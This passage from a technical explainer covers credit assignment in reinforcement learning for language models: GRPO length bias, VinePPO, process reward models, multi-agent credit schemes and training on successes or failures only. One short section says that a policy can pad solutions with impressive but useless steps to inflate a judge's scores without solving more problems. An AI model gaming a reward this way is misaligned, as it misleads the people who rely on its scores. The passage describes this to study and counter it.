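Penalizing short wrong answers raises the probability of all other answers, including long wrong ones, whose own penalties are spread too thinly across their tokens to offset the increase.

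Dr. GRPO replaces L_i with a constant, such as the maximum allowed length. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026), so every token in the group counts equally.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had mostly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter, without hurting accuracy. The other division that Dr. GRPO drops, by the group's standard deviation, can't directly favor long answers over short ones, because it scales all the answers in a group equally. R1-Zero's lengthening answers, which many people took as a sign of improving reasoning, may therefore have come partly from GRPO's formula. Liu and colleagues found the same division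 by length in all five open-source PPO programs they checked.

Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with per-answer averaging wrote much longer wrong answers than right ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it used wrong answers as well as right ones. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the pulls toward short right answers and long wrong ones roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. If so, the net effect should depend on accuracy, with hard training problems lengthening answers and easy ones shortening them.

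### Fresh continuations from the middle of an answer

The most direct way to measure a step's worth is to compare how often the policy succeeds from the points just before and after it. VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, does this by splitting each training answer into steps of roughly one line or clause. From every boundary between steps, the current policy generates *K* new continuations, normally nine, and the share that reach the correct answer estimates the value at that point. A step's advantage is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The update is correct on average for any *K*, even 1, and a larger *K* only reduces noise.

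Kazemnejad and colleagues also used continuations to test PPO's critic. From a shared starting point, they sampled five possible next steps and generated 256 continuations to find out which was best. For most of training, the critic picked the best step hardly more often than chance, while VinePPO's estimates identified it with high accuracy. Yet the critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which suggests a good critic. Explained variance can be that high if the critic distinguishes easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish good next steps from bad ones within a problem. The critic's errors also grew toward the end of solutions. The researchers suspect that it had memorized typical openings and could not handle the more varied text that followed. Unlike later recipes, theirs did not pretrain the critic on the policy's own answers.

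VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on grade-school and competition mathematics, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Generating the continuations made each round of training up to five times slower than PPO's for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on competition problems in a third of the time PPO took with the small model and two thirds with the large one.

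The comparison with GRPO is less conclusive, because each method trained on 64 answers per question and VinePPO's continuations did not count toward that limit. In the ten-choice example, nine continuations from each of ten points contain about as much text as 50 full answers. They would leave a typical error of 0.24 in the credit for each irrelevant choice before the decisive one and no error after it. Uniform credit averaged over 50 more answers would have an error of only 0.07. However, the policy only writes the continuations and does not train on them, so each takes less compute than an ordinary training answer.

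Estimating credit for larger units takes less computation. Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), which Zhang describes, starts new continuations only where the reasoning moves from one subproblem to another. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further with PROVER, which picks one segment of an agent's run and tests only the points before and after it. If the segment raised the success rate, PROVER adds credit to its tokens on top of GRPO's. Otherwise, it leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

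All these methods assume that the policy can resume from the middle of an answer. In mathematics, it only has to reread the text so far, but the results are not perfectly repeatable. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) found that 9 to 23 percent of the credit estimates at tokens where the model was nearly undecided changed when identical batches of requests were run twice. Rereading the text instead of resuming from the model's saved internal state caused further differences. These errors averaged about zero, so they matter little for VinePPO's average update but a lot for any method that labels single tokens as critical. The problem is more basic for agents, because rereading a transcript does not restore the web page or files the agent had changed. Zhang notes that resetting such an environment can take seconds or minutes.

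### Openings that answers share

Answers in the same group often begin with the same words, so their continuations can be compared without generating extra answers. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that ordinary GRPO already uses these comparisons. A process reward model scores the steps of an answer as well as its outcome. If three answers share an opening, its tokens receive three updates, one with each answer's advantage. The total is the same as if each copy of the opening had received the average advantage of the three. In effect, GRPO estimates the value of the opening from the answers that continue it.

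In one example, six answers earn rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, for an average of 0.42. The third, fourth and fifth answers share an opening and average 0.33. The shared opening therefore loses probability, even though the best answer starts with it.

The proof assumes one update per batch and no division by each answer's length. It restates the ordinary update without adding information, so GRPO may still need finer credit. The step-level signal also depends on how much text the answers share. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 99.8 percent of groups of six answers contained some overlap, but they counted even a single shared first word. The overlap increased during training as the policy became less varied.

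In GRPO, an opening shared by three answers gets three times the weight, which the developers of λ-GRPO consider a flaw. Their variant divides each token's update by the number of answers that share the text up to that point. This added about ten seconds of computation to a training run. In four pairs of runs, λ-GRPO did better in 15 of 20 benchmark comparisons. One model's average score rose from 48.4 to 55.8 percent without a KL penalty and from 53.9 to 57.4 percent with one. Some of the benchmarks are small, with margins of error of 7 to 9 points. The extra weight also makes the average update follow the gradient of expected reward, since common openings should count in proportion to how often the policy writes them. Removing it therefore changes the objective and protects promising openings from being penalized for their mostly bad continuations.

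Other methods use overlap more deliberately. *IAPO* (2026) describes two, TEMPO and TreePO, that arrange a group of answers as a tree and compute a value at each branching point. For agents, Zhang describes GiGPO, which finds environment states that different runs reached and compares the actions taken there. It needs no extra runs, but it can compare actions only in states that more than one run has visited.

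### Choosing which tokens to update

Guessing from the policy's own probabilities which tokens matter takes even less computation. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, 80/20, that updates only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, where the policy was least sure what to write next. It needs no extra answers or second model. Skipping the rest loses little, because a sampled token's own logit changes in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, and this is only 0.001 for a token with a probability of 0.999. Zhang reports that CARL, a similar method for agents, matched full training with 72 percent fewer gradient updates.

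High entropy shows that the policy had a choice, but the choice may not matter. An even choice between "so" and "thus" has as much entropy as the decisive choice in the earlier example. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instead estimates how strongly each token influences the model's final answer, either by altering the token or by using gradients, which takes less computation. It then shifts credit toward influential tokens while keeping the response's total credit the same.

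Huang and colleagues found that GRPO gradually eliminated low-probability uses of words such as "wait," "however" and "perhaps," which can open a new line of reasoning. Uniform credit may be part of the cause. A rare word appears in few answers, so there is little to offset the penalty it gets when one of them fails, and as it becomes rarer the policy has fewer chances to restore it. A general entropy bonus didn't help, because it also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost," and performance collapsed even faster.

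Their remedy, Lp-Reg, protects a token only if it appeared in an answer with negative advantage, its probability was among the lowest 1 percent in the batch (0.5 percent for a larger model), and that probability was still more than 2 percent of the most likely token's. The last condition is meant to exclude noise. An added penalty keeps the policy from driving the probability of these tokens toward zero. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.17 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above the best competing method in a comparison that included 80/20 and an entropy bonus. Each run of this size took about 8,000 GPU-hours.

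### Models that score steps

A process reward model reads a partial solution and returns a score for each step. Developers can train one on human judgments or on labels from continuations, or they can use a general language model as the judge. Scoring steps this way takes much less compute than generating new continuations, and it works even for tasks that can't be restarted partway through.

A policy can learn to raise a judge's scores without improving its solutions. Adding impressive but useless steps can increase the total of those scores, but not the total of credits calculated as changes in the chance of success, because those credits add up to the outcome. Zhang describes a partial defense called PURE, which values a solution by the score of its worst remaining step instead of the sum of its step scores, so good-looking steps can't make up for an error.

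In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested step scores on long agent tasks. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on four kinds of film-trailer editing task: choosing shots, ordering them, setting cut points, and Fine Cut, a final edit with sound and transitions. Outcome-only GRPO gave every token in a run the same advantage. In a second version, a judge model scored every turn three times, and they added half of the normalized turn score to the outcome advantage.

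This second version did worse than outcome-only GRPO on every kind of task except Fine Cut. The judge's scores helped early on by encouraging the model to use its tools and look at the footage. Later, the model reasoned for too long and made redundant tool calls. Its turn scores kept rising while it finished fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell.

In a third version, the researchers reduced the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. This kept the early benefit and gave the best overall result, 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.413 for outcome-only GRPO and 0.284 before training. Most of the gain came from Fine Cut, where outcome-only GRPO scored 0.201, the fixed weight 0.239 and the declining weight 0.293. Of the other three kinds of task, one gained 0.052 over outcome-only GRPO and two showed no gain.

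The finest-grained signal performed worst. This method used no reward and trained the model to match, token by token, the predictions of a frozen copy of itself that was given extra information. The final score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's, when the copy was given reference answers, and 0.044 when it was given a suggestion for each turn. *GEAR* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but uses the disagreement between the two copies only to distribute GRPO's advantage over an agent's run. The outcome still determines whether the run as a whole gets credit or blame.

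In successful runs, *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a judge to decide how much each round of searching contributed. In failed runs, it gives every round the same penalty, because a failure is especially hard to blame on any one round.

### More answers or finer credit

Any finer method should be compared with the simpler option of sampling more answers. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) made this comparison for its method of basing credit on the model's internal computation. On one set of tests, the method scored 61.7 percent and GRPO scored 57.5. Enlarging GRPO's batches from four prompts with four answers each to eight prompts with eight answers each raised its score to 60.2, closing almost two thirds of the gap. On problems like those used in training, a gap of about 5 points remained. GRPO was trained only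 once with the larger batches.

Zhang found no systematic study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between sampling more answers and assigning credit more finely. Individual reported gains are also hard to trust, because only 1 of the 15 reasoning papers and 9 of the 27 agent papers that Zhang checked in detail reported repeated training runs.

Zhang conjectures that finer credit becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer. The trailer experiment fits this, since Fine Cut took more than 60 turns on average under outcome-only GRPO and the other tasks took 30 to 40. But Fine Cut was also the only task graded entirely by model judges, so step scores from another model judge may have helped there for reasons unrelated to length. It's also unclear from task length alone which method causes wasteful behavior. Zhang cites earlier work that attributed agents' repeated tool calls to uniform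 credit, but in the trailer experiment redundant calls increased when the step scores kept their full weight.

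## Crediting one agent in a team

Agents that work toward one goal often share a single reward. If a team of robots searches a building and one of them finds the missing person, every robot receives the full reward, including one that stood still, and the update makes standing still more likely. Over many searches these errors average out, because the update makes standing still less likely when the team fails. As with the tokens of a long answer, the shared reward gives the right update on average but a noisy one in each run, and every extra teammate adds noise.

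Suppose 100 agents each choose with probability 1/2 to add one point to a total, and every agent's reward is that total. One agent's choice changes the total by 1, but the other 99 choices make it vary with a standard deviation of about 5. An agent can compare its average reward when it contributes with its average when it doesn't. The typical error in this comparison takes about 100 rounds to shrink to 1, the size of the real difference.

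Rewarding agents only for their own success would remove much of this noise, but it can discourage teamwork. *s³* (2026), which trains teams of language models on a shared reward, includes individual rewards as a comparison. In one of its tasks, the episode ends as soon as any agent reaches an exit. With individual rewards, at most one agent is then rewarded, and a teammate that told it the way would get nothing.

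### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied rewards that are specific to each agent but still serve the team. The best known is the difference reward. Let G be the team's reward, a_i the action of agent *i*, and a_−i the actions of all the others. The difference reward is

D_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i)

where c_i is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. The right-hand term doesn't depend on what agent *i* did. If the agent switches to another action while its teammates keep theirs, D_i and G therefore change by exactly the same amount, and anything that raises the agent's own reward also raises the team's. In the example with 100 agents, D_i is 1 for an agent that contributes and 0 for one that holds back, whatever the others do, so the noise disappears.

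A variant called the aristocrat utility subtracts the team's average reward over all the actions the agent might have taken, which avoids choosing a default. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2003) tested both versions on 100 faulty measuring devices. One agent per device decided whether to include it, and the team tried to bring the average error of the included devices close to zero. Agents that learned from the team's reward had difficulty learning at all. Those with the aristocrat utility did best, and their lead over a simple search algorithm grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of twenty with 1,000.

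### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Difference rewards usually require an extra simulation for every agent, and a sensible default action can be hard to choose. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both problems with a method called COMA. It trains one critic for the whole team, which predicts the return Q(s, a) from the state *s* and the actions *a* of all the agents. The advantage of agent *i* is

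A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_a′ π_i(a′|h_i) Q(s, (a_−i, a′))

where h_i is what the agent has observed and done so far. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages the critic's predictions over the agent's own alternatives, weighted by their probabilities.

This baseline depends on the teammates' actions but not on agent *i*'s own, so it meets Williams's condition. The agents act simultaneously, without seeing one another's choices, so fixing the teammates' actions doesn't change agent *i*'s probabilities. By Williams's argument, the baseline then leaves the average update unchanged. The argument fails if a teammate acts after seeing agent *i*'s action, because the teammate's action then depends on agent *i*'s.

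Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and had a narrow field of view. The table shows average win rates in percent. The "state value" column is for an otherwise similar method that used the team's expected return as the baseline. For separate critics, the table gives the better of two versions.

| Team | Separate critics | Team critic, state value | COMA | Hand-written rule |
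|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The counterfactual baseline scored 4 to 10 points higher than the state-value baseline, though on the mixed team a simple rule (advance, then attack one enemy at a time) beat every learned method. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls COMA very influential but says that few people use it, since newer methods tend to do better. In some cooperative tasks, PPO trained on the team's reward alone has matched methods designed to assign individual credit.

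### When two agents find the same target

Suppose a team of three agents earns a reward of 1 if any of them finds a target. Agents A and B both find it, and C does not. Without A the team would still have earned 1, so A's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0. B and C also get 0 for the same reason, so no agent gets credit for the team's success.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the reward differently. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which its arrival raises the team's reward. The Shapley value is an agent's average credit over all possible orders of arrival. With *n* agents, this works out to

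φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where S runs over the groups of teammates that don't include *i*, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the reward that group would earn alone. In the example, A arrives before B in half of the orders and then gets the full credit of 1, so A and B get one half each and C gets nothing. Shapley values always add up to what the whole team earned beyond what an empty team would earn.

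Zero is a better signal for maximizing the team's reward than half a point each, though an even split may seem fairer. Suppose B finds the target 90 percent of the time, and A would be certain to find it by searching, but A's search reduces the team's reward by 0.3. The search raises the chance of success by only 0.1, so A's difference reward for searching averages 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, which discourages the search. A's Shapley value for searching is 0.7 when B fails and 0.2 when B succeeds, or 0.25 on average, which encourages a search that makes the team worse off. In effect, Shapley credit subtracts an amount that depends on A's own action, so it doesn't meet Williams's condition.

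Zero credit also doesn't leave the team unprotected. If B starts to miss the target, A's finds begin to earn credit again.

The table shows how each scheme would score the original example and what it needs to compute.

| Scheme | Credit for A, B, C | Needed for *n* agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1, 1, 1 | Only the run itself |
| Difference reward | 0, 0, 0 | *n* extra runs, each with one agent's action replaced |
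| COMA | 0, 0, 0 if the critic is exact | A critic that predicts the team's return for every alternative action |
| Shapley value | ½, ½, 0 | The rewards of up to 2^n groups, or 1,024 for ten agents |

COMA avoids the extra runs, but its critic can reintroduce bias. Suppose B has found the target and A searches half the time and stays idle otherwise. The critic correctly predicts a reward of 1 if A searches, but it was trained on few examples of A staying idle in this situation and predicts only 0.6 for that. The baseline is then 0.8, so searching gets an advantage of +0.2 and staying idle gets −0.2, although the reward is 1 either way. As in GAE, the bias arises because the critic's predictions replace actual rewards, whereas an error in the baseline alone would only add noise.

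### One average for agents with different jobs

Developers often train teams of language models with GRPO. Each run of the team counts as one answer in the group, and every agent in the run gets the same advantage. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed why this can make training unstable. Some agents act far more often in certain runs than in others, so the rewards for their actions can differ greatly from those of the group as a whole.

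For example, suppose 90 percent of runs succeed, for a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A search agent acts once in each successful run and nine times in each failed one, because the team keeps searching when it is stuck. Half of its actions then belong to failed runs. Those get an advantage of −3, and the other half get +0.33. The mean square of these advantages is 4.6, compared with 1 for the group of runs. Feng and colleagues proved that the mean square of an agent's gradient grows by roughly the factor

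(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and μ_k and σ_k are the same statistics over agent *k*'s own actions. Their remedy, Dr. MAS, uses μ_k and σ_k to compute that agent's advantages. In the example, the search agent's advantages become +1 and −1.

The table shows average accuracy in percent. The mathematics team had a solver and a verifier. The search team had a verifier, a search agent and an agent that wrote the answer. The agents in a team either shared one model or had separate copies that trained independently.

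| Task and model size | One agent, GRPO | Team, GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion, shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion, separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion, shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion, separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3 billion, shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, 3 billion, separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
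| Search, 7 billion, shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, 7 billion, separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS did better in every setting, and the large spikes in the gradients mostly disappeared. Feng and colleagues report an overall gain of 15.2 percent on search, relative to GRPO's average score, but about three quarters of it comes from the last row. In that run, the team trained with GRPO had stopped calling its search agent. Feng and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately in this setting. Using each agent's own mean raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, and using its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9.

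Dr. MAS adjusts the scale of each agent's updates without measuring what the agent contributed, so an agent that did nothing useful in a successful run still gets a positive advantage. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment among the problems they did not solve.

### Removing an agent

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to measure contributions directly. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) describes comparing the team's result with what it would have achieved without one agent's move, but gives no formula. With a constant baseline instead, a writing score fell from 98.7 to 96.9 percent. Team-GRPO applies a difference reward to sampled answers rather than to agents.

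Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a "Thinker" writes reasoning and a "Solver" uses it to answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver earns alone, so the Thinker gets zero if the Solver would have succeeded anyway. The solo attempt is a valid baseline for the Thinker because it is a fresh sample that never includes the Thinker's text. The Solver has no matching comparison, because without the Solver there would be no answer. It learns instead from a mix of the joint and solo results.

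Under GRPO, this raised all four tested models' scores on a set of 500 competition problems by 1.0 to 2.2 points compared with a shared reward. Results were mixed on a much smaller competition set, where three models gained 10 to 15 points and one lost 12.5. With a different optimizer, one model's score on the 500 problems fell from 87.0 to 84.4 percent. The solo attempts also required extra compute.

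*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP as Shapley credit, but in practice the method computes a difference reward for each worker. It masks that worker's part of the run and scores the result again. In the earlier example, A and B would each get zero, not one half. The planner, which hands out the subtasks, gets a share of the workers' average positive credit. All the agents also receive the shared reward and a reward for valid tool calls. SHARP averaged 32.6 percent on four search benchmarks, compared with 30.8 percent for a similar team trained on a shared reward. When SHARP masks a worker, it keeps the other agents' parts of the run. If the planner wrote some of those parts after reading the worker's report, the comparison still depends on that report and can bias the update.

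*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used the full Shapley formula. Its agents searched a collection of documents for contradictions, and the team submitted every contradiction that any member claimed to have found. The researchers could therefore score any subset of the team by combining its members' claims, without rerunning the agents. Agents that reported the same true finding split the credit for it, and a wrong claim counted against the agent that made it. Half of each positive share then went to teammates whose messages the agent had cited, and the shared reward still made up a quarter of the final credit.

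With four agents, the share of claims that were correct rose from 33.3 to 58.4 percent after training with Shapley credit, but fell to 15.3 percent after training on the shared reward. Poor credit assignment may not be the only reason for the fall. The shared reward was the F1 score, which combines the share of claims that are true with the share of real contradictions found. He and colleagues proved that adding a claim raises expected F1 whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current score. The untrained team scored 10.5 percent, so even a claim with a 6 percent chance of being true would raise expected F1. Shapley credit raised F1 to 15.9 percent with four agents, but with eight agents F1 rose only from 19.5 to 20.1 percent.

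### Replacing one message

Removing an agent shows whether its presence helped, but training requires comparing the messages it could have written. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called C3, which extends the idea of VinePPO from one model to a team. C3 returns to the point where an agent was about to write, samples several alternative messages, and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one. A message's advantage is its average reward minus that of the alternatives, as in RLOO. The later agents respond afresh to each message, so C3 avoids the problem of holding their replies fixed.

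Chen and colleagues also compared C3 with a learned critic. As a reference, they ranked alternative messages in a two-agent team by running 16 continuations of each. C3's rankings, from 4 continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29, and four times as much data did not close the gap.

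They then trained the two-agent team on mathematics with three kinds of credit and eight runs per problem. On the 500 competition problems, the team scored 82.8 percent when trained with C3, 74.5 with a shared group score and 69.3 with a learned team critic, averaged over five training runs with answers limited to 512 tokens. The differences were smaller with a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method. C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points on average and the critic by 1.2, while training with the shared score became unstable.

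C3 works only if the written record contains everything that affects later agents, or if the system can restore or resample what is missing. It also needs more computation as the number of messages grows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other method in its collection that estimates counterfactual credit for single messages. In longer chains of agents, the choice of message also has less effect on the reward, which makes credit harder to measure. When Chen and colleagues ranked the opening messages twice, using separate halves of the continuations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the choice of opening message hardly affected the final reward.

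Having a model judge each agent's work takes less compute. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) does this for research teams in which a main agent assigns questions to subagents. Reports judged helpful don't receive negative advantages when the team fails, and reports judged harmful don't receive positive ones when it succeeds. This requires no extra runs of the team, but the accuracy of the credit depends on the accuracy of the judge.

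### Training without individual credit

Some developers avoid the problem by training only one agent. Kimi K2.5's developers trained it to direct subagents whose parameters stayed frozen, partly because they found it unclear how to divide the credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) instead trained every agent, giving each token the same team advantage regardless of which agent wrote it. A "CEO" agent could hire up to eight specialists, all running on one model with 120 billion parameters. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent.

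Teams of nine can therefore improve without individual credit. Each update used at least 200 groups of 16 runs, enough to average out much of the noise that individual credit would remove. Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with individual credit, which might have learned faster or from fewer runs.

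## Training on successes only or on failures only

All the methods described so far use both positive and negative advantages. Researchers have also trained language models on only one of the two, and found that only penalizing wrong answers can improve a model's mathematics almost as much as using both. Whether this works depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds.

### How one update moves the other tokens

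The earlier example with three actions used a rule for how a REINFORCE update changes the logits. The rule follows from the log-probability of the sampled token *y*, z_y − log Σ exp(z_v). Its derivative is 1 − π_y with respect to the token's own logit and −π_v with respect to the logit of any other token *v*. With step size α and advantage *A*, the changes are

Δz_y = αA(1 − π_y)

Δz_v = −αAπ_v

A penalty therefore raises the logits of all the other tokens, the likeliest ones most.

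For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The policy samples the second token, which is wrong and gets an advantage of −1. With a step size of 1, the logits change by +0.6, −0.7 and +0.1. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 1.093, 0.149 and 0.111. Dividing these by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.81, 0.11 and 0.08.

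The wrong token loses 0.19 in probability, while the favorite gains 0.21. The extra 0.02 comes from the least likely token, which loses probability even though its logit rose, because the favorite's logit rose more. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect" and notes that negative updates are common, both in GRPO and in methods that make models forget things.

For small steps, a token that the policy did not sample gains probability only if its own probability exceeds

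Σ π² − π_y

where the sum covers all tokens. In the example this threshold is 0.46 − 0.30 = 0.16, so the token at 0.1 loses. If the policy had sampled the favorite and received the same penalty, the threshold would have been negative and both other tokens would have gained. The new probabilities would have been 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Penalizing the favorite thus raises the entropy, from 0.90 to 0.98, while penalizing the second token lowers it to 0.62.

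### Learning from failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They sampled 8 answers to each problem. The reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no baseline. One version of the training used only the right answers, and another used only the wrong ones.

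The table shows results in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and the 2025 AIME. The last row is a weighted variant, described below.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@8 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
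| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training on failures alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, compared with 13.1 for GRPO, and left pass@256 at the untrained model's level. Training on successes alone also raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. Entropy on the test problems stayed close to its starting level with failures only and fell quickly with successes only, with PPO and GRPO in between. The AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes pass@256 by 3.3 points.

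Qwen3-4B has a "thinking mode," in which it reasons at length before answering, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode off. Training on failures only raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 percent, and GRPO raised it to 93.9, while training on successes only did not improve it. The untrained model scores 94.5 with thinking mode on, so the gains came mostly from bringing out an ability the model already had.

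Zhu and colleagues say that negative training preserves the model's prior, meaning the preferences it learned before this stage. They give three reasons. Penalties barely affect tokens that already have a probability near one, such as those in routine grammar. The probability taken from penalized tokens goes to other tokens according to how likely they already were. The updates stop once the model stops making mistakes.

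The first reason is correct because of the factor 1 − π_y, but the second is misleading. An update preserves the relative odds of two tokens only if it changes both logits equally, and a negative update raises the likelier token's logit more. In the example, the odds of the first token against the third rise from 6:1 to almost 10:1. Negative updates keep the ranking of the unsampled tokens but exaggerate the differences between them.

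Zhu and colleagues' formulas also understate the effect of penalizing unlikely tokens, because they use the derivative of a token's probability instead of its log-probability, which multiplies every change by π_y. In the formulas, a penalty on a token with a probability of 0.01 lowers its logit by about 0.01. But they trained on an objective that uses the ratio of current to earlier probability, as PPO does, and the first step on that objective lowers the logit by about 0.99.

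Entropy probably stayed high in their runs because a policy mostly samples tokens it considers likely, and penalizing likely tokens spreads probability out. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that strengthening the penalties on the most likely tokens in wrong answers raised entropy, while strengthening those on the least likely tokens lowered it, as the three-token example predicts.

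### The same average update

In theory, rewarding only successes and penalizing only failures have the same average update, ∇*p*, because raising the solve rate *p* is the same as lowering the failure rate 1 − *p*. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, successes-only training is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0, and failures-only training is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1.

If the first and third tokens in the example are both right, either method changes the three logits by +0.18, −0.21 and +0.03 on average. With small steps, the third token then loses a little probability even though it is right. The tendency to favor tokens that are already likely is therefore a general property of softmax policies and does not come from penalties alone.

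The differences in the experiments must come from noise or from departures from the plain formula. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, took several gradient steps per batch, so the later steps used slightly old samples, and a baseline can then change even the average update. Noise probably matters too. When the policy solves a prompt every time, failures-only training has nothing to penalize and makes no update. Successes-only training keeps strengthening whichever right answers the policy samples, and a few of them can crowd out the rest. Failures-only training is noisier than successes-only training on prompts the policy almost never solves.

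Weighted-REINFORCE lowers the reward for a right answer to 0.1 and keeps the penalty of 1 for a wrong one. This is equivalent to using rewards of 1 and 0 with a fixed baseline of 0.91 and a step size 1.1 times as large, so it resembles the high, "non-committal" baselines that Chung and colleagues studied in bandits. Weighted-REINFORCE tied with PPO for the best pass@1 on MATH and had the best AIME score at every *k* except 1. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone, but not with Weighted-REINFORCE.

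### Learning from successes alone

Training on successes is much older and simpler. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared a version called RAFT with GRPO, using four answers per prompt. They also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping.

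On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.6 percent before training, 52.3 with RAFT, 56.1 with RAFT++ and 56.3 with GRPO. The corresponding scores for Llama 3.2 3B were 13.1, 25.9, 27.6 and 28.4. These scores measure average accuracy, so they would not show the loss at high *k* that Zhu and colleagues found. But RAFT++ lost entropy much faster than GRPO. It learned faster for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens in right answers gain more probability, kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training.

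In the same experiments, REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 did worse than RAFT++, scoring 53.9 percent with Qwen and 24.2 percent with Llama. In tests on the Llama model, most of the harm came from prompts where every answer was wrong. Removing those prompts improved the training reward more than any other single change, while removing prompts where every answer was right had little effect. Xiong and colleagues concluded that GRPO's main benefit over plain REINFORCE is that it ignores groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because subtracting the group's mean reward also gives those groups zero advantage but did not improve the reward on its own.

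### Strong and weak starting models

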